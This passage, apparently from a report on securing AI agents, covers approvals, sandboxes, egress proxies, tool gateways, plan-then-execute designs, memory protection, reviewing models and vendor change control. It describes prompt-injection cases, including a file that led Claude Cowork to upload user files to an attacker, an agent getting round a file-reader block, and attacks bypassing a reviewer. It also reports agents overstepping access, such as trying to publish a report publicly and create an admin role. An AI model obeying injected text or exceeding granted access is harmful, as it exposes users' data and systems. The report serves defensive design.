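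OpenAI recommends showing the approver the proposed effect, the affected system and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. For the lapsing subscription, the clerk should see the vendor, the price and that approval would commit the company to another year of document signing. A request that named only the payment tool would give the clerk almost none of this information. SpruceID, an identity software company, adds that a request should make sense out of context, since the approver may read it hours later without having followed the task. The approver must also have the authority to agree to the specific action, since a clerk who can approve invoices may have no right to sign contracts.

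In their draft, Kasselman and colleagues require the authorisation server to issue a grant, for example after asking the person through an app on their phone. A click in the agent's own window does not count as authorisation, so faulty or compromised software that skips the question or misreports the answer gets no credential. They acknowledge that the protocol they suggest for this is poorly suited to approvals in the middle of a task.

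### Approval fatigue

People who receive too many approval requests may stop reading them. NIST calls this consent fatigue and compares it to a known attack in which someone with a stolen password sends the victim repeated sign-in prompts until the victim approves one. If agents ask too often, NIST expects users to start clicking "allow" just to keep the work moving.

This evidence is indirect, because NIST gives no figures for how often people approve agents' requests or how many harmful ones they miss. The comparison is also inexact, because an unexpected sign-in prompt is itself suspicious, whereas an agent's user expects prompts and wants the task to continue, which may make careless approval more likely. If an agent asks 40 times a day and one request in 2,000 is harmful, its user will see a harmful one about every 50 working days, after approving nearly 2,000 harmless ones. A high approval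 rate wouldn't prove carelessness, though, because most requests may deserve approval. A more informative measure would be how many harmful requests people catch.

MCP's elicitation feature allows requests to the user for more information during a task. Someone could misuse it to ask for a password, and a user who supplied one would again be sharing a login. The protocol includes a warning against using the feature for sensitive information.

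The usual way to reduce approval fatigue is to ask for approval less often. OpenAI recommends clear descriptions and well-chosen thresholds, so that routine work continues and unusual effects stand out. The invoice agent could pay bills that match a purchase order without asking, but ask for approval when there is a new contract or the bank details have changed. When an agent does need more access, OpenAI prefers to grant it for a limited time rather than permanently.

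NIST also mentions "flight plans", in which a person approves a set of actions before the agent starts. This replaces many small interruptions with one decision at a time when the person is more likely to be paying attention. But a control outside the model has to enforce the plan, and a user may skim a forty-step plan as carelessly as forty separate prompts.

When agents ask for approval less often, more actions go ahead without review, so misclassifying an action does more harm. If a company has wrongly listed changes to bank details as routine, no approval request will reveal the error. The agencies therefore advise starting with low-risk tasks and giving agents more freedom in stages as evidence accumulates. But OpenAI warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work can push people towards less governed tools. A clerk who is tired of approval requests may lend an agent a login again.

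## What can sandboxes, network limits and separation of untrusted data contain?

Narrow credentials limit which business systems an agent can use, but not what its code can do on the machine where it runs or where it can send data it has already read. Four kinds of enforced control help limit both, though each leaves some risk.

| Control | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| File and process isolation | Access to files, programs and keys outside the agent's workspace | Damage inside the workspace, and misuse of data the agent may read |
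| Egress control | Connections to unapproved destinations | Theft through an approved destination |
| Tool gateway | Tool calls that break a written policy | Permitted calls made for the wrong reason, and actions that bypass the gateway |
| Limit at the affected system | Effects beyond the limit, whatever route the request took | Harm within the limit, and harm in other systems |

### Isolating files and processes

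A sandbox restricts which parts of a machine a program can access. If the program tries to open a file outside those parts, the operating system blocks the attempt, whatever the model's output was. Pirch and colleagues tested how well this works in four open-source agents. They ran each agent in a virtual machine, restored the machine to a clean state before every attack, and monitored the operating system to check whether the forbidden action took place.

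Five of the researchers' attacks tried to reach protected parts of the agent or its host machine, for example to overwrite the agent's program or collect stored passwords. All five worked against OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default. None worked against Nanobot after the researchers switched on its optional sandbox. IronClaw and NemoClaw each stopped four of the five. The researchers attributed the two failures to minor mistakes, which let an attacker change IronClaw's settings and read NemoClaw's built-in instructions.

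A sandbox around the whole agent doesn't isolate its users from one another. In all four products, one user could extract data from another user's session. A company whose departments share an agent would need a separate session and workspace for each user.

The restriction also has to cover every program the agent starts. Anthropic says the operating system applies the sandbox's limits to every command run by its coding agent, Claude Code, including other companies' tools. A check inside a single tool is weaker. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", reports in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that the file reader in Google's coding tool Antigravity refused to open certain protected files, but the model got at them another way.

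Even in a perfect sandbox, an agent can delete work in its own folder or misuse a key stored there, so Anthropic recommends keeping credentials out of the sandbox.

### Why an approved destination can still leak data

Egress control usually works through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that receives each outgoing request and blocks it if the destination isn't on an approved list. Claude Code's built-in proxy filters by the name of the requested site and doesn't inspect the encrypted traffic, so it can't check what the agent sends to an approved site.

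Approving a domain gives an agent access to every function reachable through it, InfoQ (2026) concludes from a case involving Claude Cowork, Anthropic's office agent. InfoQ describes an outside report in which a malicious file led the agent to upload a user's files to an attacker's account on Anthropic's own file service. The upload passed the destination check because Anthropic's domain was on the approved list. The designers had assumed that traffic to Anthropic served the user whose computer sent it. Anthropic then added a proxy that accepts only the session token issued to that user's virtual machine.

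An approved list can also go out of date. Salesforce's agent was allowed to load images from a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers registered the domain and received customers' contact data until Salesforce corrected the list.

Reading a web page can leak data too, because the site's owner can see which address the agent requested. Anthropic had restricted Claude's web tool to addresses from the user or a search, but the tool also accepted links on pages it had already fetched. In July 2026 Willison described how a researcher used this exception to learn a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since removed the exception.

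Messages are even harder to control. Of the four agents in the study by Pirch and colleagues, only NemoClaw blocked visits to arbitrary web addresses, but all four sent messages to people they had no authority to contact. A network filter that allows connections to a chat service can't distinguish a message to a colleague from one to a stranger.

A filter on recipients can block messages to unapproved addresses, but a message to an approved contact can still reveal confidential information. Suppose an invoice agent tells an approved supplier that the company would accept a price of $40,000. The email contains no password or account number, but it gives away a confidential negotiating limit if the supplier didn't already know that figure. The filter can't catch this because a list of addresses doesn't record what the company has told each supplier.

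To stop data from leaving through live web requests, Lockdown Mode, an optional setting in ChatGPT, restricts browsing to stored copies of pages, so that no live request leaves OpenAI's network. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, the setting also disables some features entirely when the company can't give strong guarantees about them. Hostile text in a stored page can still distort the answer. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* reports OpenAI's warning that data might still leave through connected apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques. The user also loses live information and much of what makes ChatGPT useful as an agent.

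### Tool gateways and limits at the affected system

A tool gateway stands between the agent and its tools and checks each proposed call. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) describes one that treats everything from the agent as untrusted, including the arguments it writes. The gateway gets the agent's identity from the platform that runs the agent, so the agent can't claim a more powerful one. It then applies two policies, one for the data and one for the agent, and the agent's policy can only narrow what the data's owner allows. If the gateway can't establish the identity or load a policy, it refuses the call.

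This design still depends on a good deal of software working correctly. A connector must translate each request and response into a form that the policy can check. If it leaves out the recipient's address, for example, no rule about recipients will work. The design also assumes that the agent can't reach a tool by another path, which would be false if the agent had an unrestricted command line. Pirch and colleagues also note that an add-on may replace a trusted tool with a malicious one of the same name. They recommend fixing the list of tools in advance, recording where each tool came from and checking the arguments of every call.

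Some sequences of tool calls are harmful even though each call is harmless on its own. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) proposes rules that take the agent's earlier calls into account. In its example, a research assistant that has just read an untrusted document can't open confidential files until the user confirms. It also can't email confidential material unless a separate step has cleared it for release. These rules depend on accurate labels. If the model summarises a confidential contract and the summary loses the label, the gateway will let the summary through.

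A limit in the affected system doesn't depend on the gateway, because it applies to every request that arrives. The payment system can refuse a payment to an unknown account even if the request was made with a stolen token or by a forgotten script. But it controls only payments, so the company needs similar limits in its email system, its customer database and anywhere else the agent can do serious harm. A gateway is a useful addition because it can apply one policy across all of them.

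### The coding agent and the hostile repository

In OpenAI's example of how these layers work together, a coding agent fixing a bug reads a hostile instruction to install an unapproved software package and disable a security test. The agent may read the code, run approved tests and open a draft pull request (a proposed change for others to review), but it has no authority to bypass security controls or put code into production.

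The developer could instruct the agent to ignore such text, but OpenAI calls instructions alone a weak defence. The table shows what the other layers would do if the agent obeyed the text. The second row goes slightly beyond OpenAI's account, which doesn't specify when the package check happens.

| What the agent attempts | What blocks or limits it | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Install the unapproved package | A policy on dependencies refuses it | Wasted time |
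| Run the package's code, if that policy applies only to the final change | The sandbox restricts its files, and egress control its destinations | Damage in the workspace, or a leak through an approved destination |
| Disable the security test | Repository protections reject the change | Other harmful code that the test doesn't detect |
| Put the change into production | The agent's authority covers proposals but not merging | A reviewer may later approve a harmful draft |

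Installing a package can run its code, so it matters when a company checks packages. Checking only when someone merges a change would keep a malicious package out of the company's product, but the package's code might already have run on the agent's machine. Logs would then help investigators work out what that code accessed.

OpenAI accepts that the agent may waste time or propose a harmful change, since neither affects production by itself. The last row is the weakest point. The repository can require a review of the draft, but nothing in the example guarantees that the reviewer will notice a subtle flaw.

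### The lethal trifecta

All of these controls take effect after an agent has proposed something. A company can also design an agent so that hostile text has little to work with. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three abilities that are dangerous in combination:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate externally

An attacker can use an agent to steal data if the agent can read the attacker's instructions, access the data and send it out. If the agent lacks any one of these abilities, this kind of theft fails. An invoice agent can easily have all three, since it reads suppliers' emails, looks up financial records and answers queries.

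Willison recommends removing one ability, usually external communication, because agents often need the other two. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) turns this into a rule that software can enforce. In its fictional company, if a task would let an agent both read the database and send external email or make web requests, the system removes the external permissions. The invoice agent could then look up a disputed payment, but a person or a separate program would have to send the answer.

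The trifecta is a design rule, so it has no test score. The argument for it is that an agent can't send data through a channel it doesn't have. Its main weakness, as Willison acknowledges, is that it covers only data theft. An agent hijacked by prompt injection can still do harm without revealing any secrets, for example by deleting records or paying a false invoice.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the idea to cover such actions. It allows an agent at most two of three properties in one session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as a person's approval, or start a new session with an empty context.

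In Meta's examples, a travel assistant that reads the web and has access to its user's private details must get the user's approval before it books anything, and a coding agent that can change internal systems may read only material from trusted authors. An agent's permissions can also change during a session. It might search the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

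Meta published no measurements of how much the rule reduces successful attacks or how many tasks it prevents, but each agent in the examples loses either some information or some independence. If a company requires human approval when an agent has all three properties, it also faces the problem of people who approve without reading. Meta acknowledges this problem and calls the rule a supplement to least privilege.

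Willison at first welcomed the rule, then added an objection to his post *New prompt injection papers*. Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrusted input and the power to make changes as safe, but an agent with both can do harm without access to private data. For example, an agent that sorts public bug reports could follow instructions in a malicious report and close all the others. The rule reduces the worst outcomes, but an agent that follows it may still be unsafe.

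A group of agents can also break the rule even when each agent follows it. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) traces where text can travel between agents. The group breaks the rule if untrusted text and private data can both reach an agent that can make changes. For example, one agent might read suppliers' emails and a second might read bank records, with both sending notes to a third that makes payments. Checking each agent alone would find nothing wrong. The paper proposes passing on only specific fields from the incoming message, so that no model reads the sender's free text. The payment agent might then receive an invoice number and an amount, but not a supplier's legitimate explanation of a discount.

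### Plans made before the agent reads anything

Most agents decide each step after reading the result of the last one. This helps them adapt, but it also means a hostile web page can influence their next action. A plan-then-execute agent writes a complete program from the user's request before it sees any outside content, and then runs the program. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2026) argues that web agents should work this way by default.

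Suppose a user asks an agent to add the highest-rated noise-cancelling headphones under $200 to their shopping cart. The program searches the shop, removes anything above the limit, sorts the rest by rating and adds the top result. An instruction in a review to buy a $2,000 pair has no effect, because the price limit is part of the code. If a task requires judgement, such as summarising reviews, the program can call a separate model that reads the text but has no tools and can't change the plan.

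In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built Baya, an agent of this kind. They compared it with two agents that decide step by step, one of which could also call website functions directly. They measured usefulness on 581 tasks in simulated websites and security on a separate set of injection attacks.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Time taken |
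|---|---|---|---|
| Baya | 77.8% | 0% | 327 seconds |
| Step by step, browser and website functions | 66.7% | 16.2% | 87 seconds |
| Step by step, browser only | 55.1% | 25.5% | 60 seconds |

Baya was safer and more useful, but it took nearly four times as long as the agent with website functions and more than five times as long as the browser-only agent.

Some of the gain in usefulness probably comes from the website functions, since they also helped the step-by-step agent. The researchers prepared these functions by hand for each site, filling gaps in its interfaces and documenting rules that its developers had left out. A company would have to do the same for each application and keep the work up to date.

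The 0% figure covers attacks that make the agent take actions outside its task. Chow and colleagues exclude attacks that only change the task's outcome, such as a seller tricking the agent into choosing a counterfeit. An invoice agent with a fixed plan could likewise pay the wrong account if the plan took the account number from a malicious email.

The main objection is that some tasks can't be planned in advance. If a user asks an agent to find an email from their boss and follow the instructions in it, the steps depend on the email. Piet and colleagues found no such tasks in WebArena, a collection of web tasks, and judged that 81% of the tasks there needed no model once the program was running. But a customer-service agent takes much of its work from incoming messages, so the share of tasks that can't be planned could be quite different in a company.

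*Twin Agent* (2026) offers a compromise for work that requires exploration. One agent reads the untrusted material and sends short, restricted hints to another, which takes the privileged actions. The restriction limits what an attacker can pass to the second agent, but a misleading hint can still influence it.

### CaMeL and labels on data

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, adds protection for the data that a plan handles. Willison welcomed it as progress on prompt injection after two and a half years with very little. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that a privileged model, which never sees untrusted text, turns the user's request into restricted Python code, while a quarantined model extracts information from the untrusted text. A separate interpreter runs the code and calls the tools.

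The interpreter also labels each value with its source and who may read it, and checks these labels before it calls a tool. If the invoice agent extracts an account number from an email, the label shows that it came from an outsider. A fixed plan alone would allow a false payment to that account, but a policy can use the label to block payment to any account number that didn't come from the company's own supplier records.

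The company has to write these policies for each tool, which takes considerable work and makes CaMeL hard to compare with other defences. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) left it out of one comparison because the test's general-purpose setup couldn't represent CaMeL's interpreter and policies without replacing the core of the defence. The measurements for Baya show what a fixed plan can achieve on the web, but they don't test CaMeL's labels.

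The main objection to CaMeL is that its guarantee depends on its assumptions. *SoK* (2026) points out that CaMeL needs a trustworthy request and correct policies, and that several permitted data flows may combine into a harmful one. Information can also leak through side channels, such as whether an action took place. If a user pastes hostile text into the request, the privileged model will plan from it.

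Untrusted data can still determine which branch of the plan the agent follows. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, calls this branch steering. If the plan is to pay invoices marked "approved" and return the rest, a forged mark could trigger a payment without adding a step to the plan.

### Protecting memory

A fixed plan protects the current task, but hostile text stored in memory can affect a later one. Pirch and colleagues found that an add-on could write directly into the memory of three of the four agents they studied. The test did not apply to the fourth, IronClaw. They recommend recording the source of each memory and cleaning its content before the agent stores it.

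*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* proposes a stricter control. A gate compares the source of information with the part of memory where the agent is trying to save it, and by default blocks all saves to memory that several users share. A hostile email to one clerk then couldn't affect another clerk's agent, though it could still affect the first clerk's. However, agents also can't easily share useful lessons, such as a supplier's new invoice format.

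Other defences examine the memories themselves. A-MemGuard checks whether related memories agree, which helps only if most of them are sound, and it requires extra computing and storage. SMSR uses secret keys to verify where a memory came from. According to *SoK*, SMSR's evaluation used mainly synthetic company scenarios, with a language model as the judge. Neither approach would catch a false statement from a trusted source, such as an employee who mistyped an account number.

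There is little evidence on attacks that build up across sessions. Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* and found no benchmark for them. One attack in the survey planted false memories 98.2% of the time. Chu classified the papers alone, and newer benchmarks may exist because the search ended in April 2026. Until a company finds a benchmark that tests an agent like its own, it has little basis for trusting a memory filter with bank details. The payment system can avoid relying on the filter by taking bank details from the supplier record instead of the agent's memory.

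### The case for a reviewing model

Enforced controls handle clear rules well, but many actions are harmful only in certain contexts. A reviewing model can take context into account without the fatigue that affects human approvers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) argues for replacing most approval requests with this kind of review. It also gives figures on approval fatigue, which NIST's warning did not.

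Claude Code's users approved 97% of permission requests. In an experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the reviewing model blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have cared less about the consequences, but the gap between them and the model is large.

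The reviewer also catches mistakes that involve no attacker. At Anthropic, it blocked an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. It also blocked an agent that was asked for read-only access to billing data and tried to create a role with full administrative control.

The evidence on prompt injection is less clear. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each against three Claude models, and none succeeded with the reviewer on. But only 0.09% succeeded with it off, so most of the resistance came from the models. The reviewer in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had a clearer effect, reducing the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. The attacks had been developed against an older Claude model and were not adapted to either reviewer.

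In a separate test, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The reviewer missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. These attacks were designed to find its weaknesses, so the miss rate in ordinary use may be lower. Anthropic says the reviewer doesn't eliminate risk and recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production systems.

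### The case for enforced controls, and how to combine the two

Willison has long argued that a filter that stops 95% of attacks fails by web security standards, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. He accepts that Claude Code's auto mode is better than constant approvals, but wanted more independent confirmation that it resists injection. Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that got past auto mode about 80% of the time, according to Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. Rehberger and Willison both conclude that unattended agents need to run in a sandbox with restricted network access and no access to valuable credentials.

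Anthropic accepts that any probabilistic defence will sometimes miss, so it puts most of its engineering effort into containment. Enforced controls can also fail, as happened with IronClaw's settings and Cowork's approved domain. But once someone finds such a flaw, engineers can usually correct the rule and test the correction. It is much harder to show that a model will now recognise every harmful request.

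A company that relied only on enforced controls could forbid the invoice agent to send any email, but if it needs the agent to answer suppliers, the rules will allow some harmful messages. A reviewer might notice the one that reveals a negotiating limit, and might also question the renewal of the lapsing subscription.

Defence in depth means using several layers of protection so that one failure alone doesn't cause serious harm. OpenAI gives each layer a different job: instructions improve the model's judgement, isolation contains its code, the affected system enforces business rules, and approval settles unclear cases. Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. Several filters may all miss the same well-written malicious email, whereas a payment system that checks supplier records doesn't read the email.

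OpenAI's measure of blast radius counts only enforced controls, so adding a reviewer to the invoice agent doesn't reduce it. The reviewer may make a wrong payment less likely, but the largest payment the agent could make stays the same until someone lowers the limit in the payment system.

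## How can protections keep up with changing products?

A limit in the payment system still works after an agent's model changes, but the security review behind it may no longer describe the agent. In the six agencies' procurement scenario, the agent's surroundings changed after its only review. Vendors of commercial products also change the agent itself. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* list changes on nine days between 1 and 26 October 2026.

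### How a review goes out of date

Anthropic's Microsoft 365 connector, which links Claude to a company's email, calendar, files and Teams chats, could at first only search and read. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, the connector gained tools in July 2026 to send email, manage calendar events and update files. It could also send Teams messages from September. A company that had approved the connector when it was read-only now had one that could also act on what it read.

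Existing customers got these tools only after a Microsoft administrator consented to new permissions and the company enabled the tools in Claude. But according to Anthropic's *Set up the Microsoft 365 connector*, this will change for most business customers that added the connector before 9 November 2026. On or after 9 December, Anthropic will turn on any of their write tools that are still blocked only by default, and Claude will ask a person before each use. To keep a tool off, an administrator must explicitly set it, or the whole connector, to "Blocked". A reviewer who saw in October that the tools were off and left the settings alone would have approved settings that were due to change.

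The connector's write tools also need Microsoft permissions, so revoking those permissions is a second way to block the tools. However, an administrator can restore them by accident. Some Teams tools fail if the company consented before Anthropic added a newer permission, and the fix is to consent again. This grants the connector's full current set of permissions, including any write permissions the company had deliberately revoked, so Anthropic tells administrators to revoke those again afterwards.

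ChatGPT had changed in a similar way a year earlier. InfoQ's *OpenAI Adds Full MCP Support to ChatGPT Developer Mode* (2025) reports that custom connectors gained write actions, whereas ChatGPT's built-in tools had mainly fetched data.

A new model can change an agent's behaviour even when the agent's permissions stay the same. When OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 to Enterprise customers' chats on 7 October 2026, it used an existing access setting and gave administrators no new preview period. Companies that had left the setting on received the model automatically, though administrators could turn it off. Eight days earlier, OpenAI had required administrators to enable GPT-6.1 Sol before staff could use it for agent work, so customers can't assume every new model will arrive the same way.

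New memory features can undermine a review that assumed each task starts with an empty context. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business release notes* report that Computer History, a feature that requires ChatGPT's stored memories, has arrived in Europe. It stays off until an administrator enables it and a staff member opts in, so the company can review it first.

A new combination of tools can also make a review out of date. OpenAI's guide for security managers recommends testing combinations as well as single tools, for example a command line with unrestricted network access. The work grows quickly, since 20 tools make 190 pairs and a 21st adds 20 more. Grouping tools by their effects first, such as reading private data or sending messages, would leave fewer combinations to test.

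### Inventories, approved versions and component lists

A company can't review changes to an agent it doesn't know about. OpenAI recommends an inventory that records each agent's owner and purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take. A similar list of tools records each tool's owner, which agents may use it, and what effect it should have. If an email tool gains a forwarding function, the company can use these lists to see who should review the change and which agents it affects.

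The inventory doesn't restrict agents unless something enforces it. A gateway can do this by refusing calls to unlisted tools, so an agent can't start using a tool just because it has found one. Agents are likely to find unlisted tools, since Anthropic's directory alone lists more than 950 MCP servers.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies also recommend restricting agents to approved versions of each tool and regularly checking that those versions are secure. ChatGPT has a similar control for custom MCP servers. OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* explains that when an administrator approves a server, ChatGPT saves a "frozen" snapshot of its tools and the inputs they accept. If the server's developer later rewrites a description or adds an action, the change doesn't take effect until an administrator reviews and publishes it. On the Enterprise plan,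 ChatGPT shows the administrator how existing actions differ from their old versions and leaves new actions off by default.

The snapshot protects against altered tool descriptions, but the operator of the other firm's server could still change what a tool does without changing its description. ChatGPT doesn't alert administrators when an app needs review. If the live server no longer matches the snapshot, calls may fail, and the administrator may learn of the change only when a user complains.

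For many other apps, the company chooses a policy for new actions in advance. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* lists three: enable all new actions, enable only new read actions, or disable new actions. The defaults vary by plan. When OpenAI moved its actions for Google Docs, Sheets and Slides into the Google Drive app, they were off by default for Enterprise customers but on for Business customers.

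A software bill of materials lists the components in a program. The agencies recommend using these lists when buying agents, and OpenAI recommends one for each agent. If researchers find a flaw in a package such as mcp-remote, a company can search its lists for affected agents instead of inspecting each one. The lists don't reveal flaws that nobody has found yet.

The tampered version of Amazon Q Developer, 1.84.0, was an official release, so it would have passed a check that it came from Amazon. A company could have used a component list to identify the affected computers afterwards, while a rule allowing only approved versions could have kept the release out until someone reviewed it. That rule also delays security fixes, so a company that uses it needs a fast way to approve urgent updates.

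### Reviews and tests after a change

OpenAI recommends reviewing an agent again when it gains tools, data access, autonomy or a new execution environment, if the change could alter the agent's impact. Newly exposed actions should stay blocked until the owner reviews them. Because the review depends on what the agent can do, a connector that gains a write action needs a new review even if the vendor calls the update minor.

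OpenAI's checklist doesn't name a new model as a trigger, which is surprising given how much models differ. The six agencies say developers should test an agent, among other times, when its model, tools or access change. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and said it supports continuous monitoring and updating. The proof is a reason to keep testing, but each company still has to decide what to test after a given update.

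To compare models, a company can run the same tasks and attacks on the old and new versions, using its own tools and permissions. It should run each test many times, because a few runs can miss rare failures. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about an 82% chance of passing 20 independent runs in a row. It takes about 300 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. Few teams could do this by hand for every scenario after every update, so they would need to automate the tests and focus on the most harmful actions.

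### More autonomy in stages

Under the agencies' staged approach, an invoice agent might start by only drafting payments, then pay small invoices that match a purchase order, and later handle larger ones. The agencies want organizations to use continuous evaluation to decide when to extend an agent's access and when to reduce it after failures. They also recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.

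Before expanding the agent's access, OpenAI recommends that the company write down how the agent could fail or be abused, what can influence its decisions and which actions need approval. The security team should also confirm that its monitoring and recovery plans cover the new access. Without this review, the company might take a month of successful drafts as a reason to let the agent make payments, even though drafting doesn't test any of the controls on payments.

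Reversing a change also takes preparation. A company can quickly withdraw a permission, but it can return to an earlier model only if it has kept a copy or the vendor still offers it. The agencies therefore recommend version records and a tested way to restore known good behaviour.

The agencies are more cautious than OpenAI about giving agents autonomy. They advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks for now, and considering whether a simpler solution would work. Taken literally, their advice would probably rule out an agent that pays invoices without approval, even if it had performed well in earlier stages.

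### What vendors must provide, and how much notice they give

Most of these measures depend partly on the vendor, especially when it hosts the agent.

| Measure | What the company can do alone | What it needs from the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Record its agents, owners and permissions | An accurate list of each tool's actions |
| Approved versions | Hold back updates to software it runs | A way to refuse or delay changes to hosted products |
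| Component list | Search the lists it holds | A list for the vendor's software |
| Review after a change | Decide which changes need review | Notice before the change takes effect |
| Repeated testing | Write and run its own tests | Access to the new model before staff use it |
| Staged autonomy | Grant and withdraw permissions | An earlier version to return to |

Vendors give widely varying notice of product changes. On 17 September 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT's access to Word would be on by default from 1 October, two weeks later. On 11 September, it announced that it would retire custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that customers had set up for particular tasks. Enterprise customers could keep creating them for about six weeks and had three months until the standard retirement date of 11 December, with a later date for some.

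Microsoft gave customers about a month to prepare for each of two changes to how its Copilot assistant uses Anthropic's models, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Using the Microsoft 365 Connector for Claude* (2026). A notice on 31 March told customers that to keep using the models, they had to accept Anthropic as a subprocessor (a supplier that handles data for Microsoft) before 1 May. A second notice, on 3 April, covered a setting for Word, Excel and PowerPoint that had to be in place by 4 May.

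These dates apply to individual changes and don't commit the vendors to the same notice for future changes. OpenAI also said its retirement dates might change. Its clearest standing commitment is that ChatGPT won't apply changes to a custom MCP server until an administrator publishes them, but ChatGPT doesn't send an alert when a change is waiting. A company that needs a guaranteed notice period would have to get one in its contract.

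Vendors can't give advance notice of accidental changes. OpenAI has reported a fault that automatically disabled write actions for some ChatGPT connectors. The fault was inconvenient but relatively safe, because it removed permissions rather than adding them. It is still a reason to compare an agent's live settings with the approved ones regularly, even when the vendor hasn't announced a change.

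### The records needed to reconstruct an action

Some harmful changes will get past every review, so companies also need to detect and investigate what their agents do. OpenAI's minimum set of records includes:

- who started the work, which agent did it and for what task
- the relevant context and policy, with sensitive content removed or kept to a minimum
- the tool action and its destination
- any approvals required, and what the enforced controls decided
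- the result and its actual effect
- links to the company's other security records

The records needed to investigate an incident are spread across several systems. If an invoice agent pays the wrong account, the gateway's records can show what payment it requested and under whose authority. The machine's records can show whether someone had altered the agent's software. The harness's records can help explain why the agent made the request and show which credential it used. If the agent's identity is linked to its component list, investigators can also check whether the error began with an update.

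The agencies recommend denying agents write access to their logs, using several independent monitors to compare the agents' reports with system records, and setting up automatic alerts or pauses for when behaviour departs from a normal pattern. After a model update, the team may need to work out the normal pattern again, since the new model could use its tools differently even when nothing is wrong.

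Products don't always mark an agent's actions. Emails that Claude sends through the Microsoft 365 connector include a header identifying them as agent-initiated, but its Teams messages, file changes and calendar changes have no such mark. Someone reading a Teams message would need other records to tell whether the employee or Claude sent it.

To protect privacy, OpenAI recommends storing references and decisions instead of full content where possible. An investigator may then know that a particular email influenced a payment but have to retrieve the email itself from the mail system, where it may have been deleted.

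### Stopping, revoking and recovering

Stopping an agent ends a running program, while revoking its credentials cancels its authority to use other systems. Suppose an invoice agent has passed 12 payments to a payment agent. Stopping the invoice agent leaves the payment agent running with a valid token. Revoking that token prevents new requests, but a payment system that has already accepted the payments may still process them. OpenAI therefore advises responders to do both and then check that work passed to other systems has stopped.

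The two steps may take place at different companies. Anthropic's *Connect to Microsoft 365* explains that when someone disconnects a personal Microsoft account, Claude loses access, but the permission remains active in the Microsoft account until the person removes it there. For a work account, Anthropic's *Microsoft 365 connector security guide* explains that an owner can shut down the whole connector in Claude, but blocking only its access to email requires revoking a permission in Microsoft's administration centre. A responder who can use only Claude's controls may therefore be unable to block email alone.

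OpenAI divides incident response into four stages. Responders stop active work, contain the problem by removing the narrowest dangerous capability, recover by repairing the damage, and learn from the incident by improving policies or tests. OpenAI would limit automatic responses to limited measures that the company has approved in advance, and leave serious or unclear cases to people. It also recommends drills before agents get broad autonomy, including drills for a compromised tool and an attempted transfer of sensitive data.

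The October 2026 practices from NIST and its partner agencies add that an organisation should verify and strengthen its containment before it restarts an agent. They also cover near misses, which are events that could foreseeably have become incidents. If a payment system blocks an agent's attempt to renew a subscription, the company loses nothing, but it learns that the agent's task needs clearer limits.

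Recovery depends on what the agent did. When Claude deletes a file through the Microsoft connector, staff can restore it from the recycle bin. When it creates a calendar event, Microsoft 365 automatically sends invitations, and recipients still know what they read after the event is deleted. A company can't reliably take back a confidential price once a supplier has seen it. Stolen passwords are easier to deal with because the company can replace them, but it can't undo what the thief has already done with them.

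Payments fall in between. By early November, investigators and others had frozen or intercepted less than half of the assets stolen in the Binance theft. The six agencies advise companies to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. A recovery plan offers little protection when nobody can reverse an action, so the control has to work before the action takes place.

### When staff go around the controls

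These reviews and approvals take time, and a common objection is that the delay pushes staff towards tools the company doesn't control. An employee waiting two weeks for approval of a connector might paste customer records into a personal account instead. The company's inventory would then look complete but omit the account holding those records.

OpenAI accepts this risk and recommends making controls easier to work with. When a control blocks a task, the people running the agent should know which limit applied and what evidence would justify an exception. If the task needs more access, the agent should pause and request it. Starting with a clearly defined purpose also helps the company limit access without obstructing the agent's work.

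The objection is plausible, but OpenAI gives no figures on how often strict controls drive staff away, and it benefits commercially when companies let agents do more. The Vercel breach shows how much damage an employee's use of an outside AI tool can cause, although nobody has reported that strict controls led the employee to use it. The risk is a reason to speed up approvals and drop needless ones, but not to remove the limit on payments.

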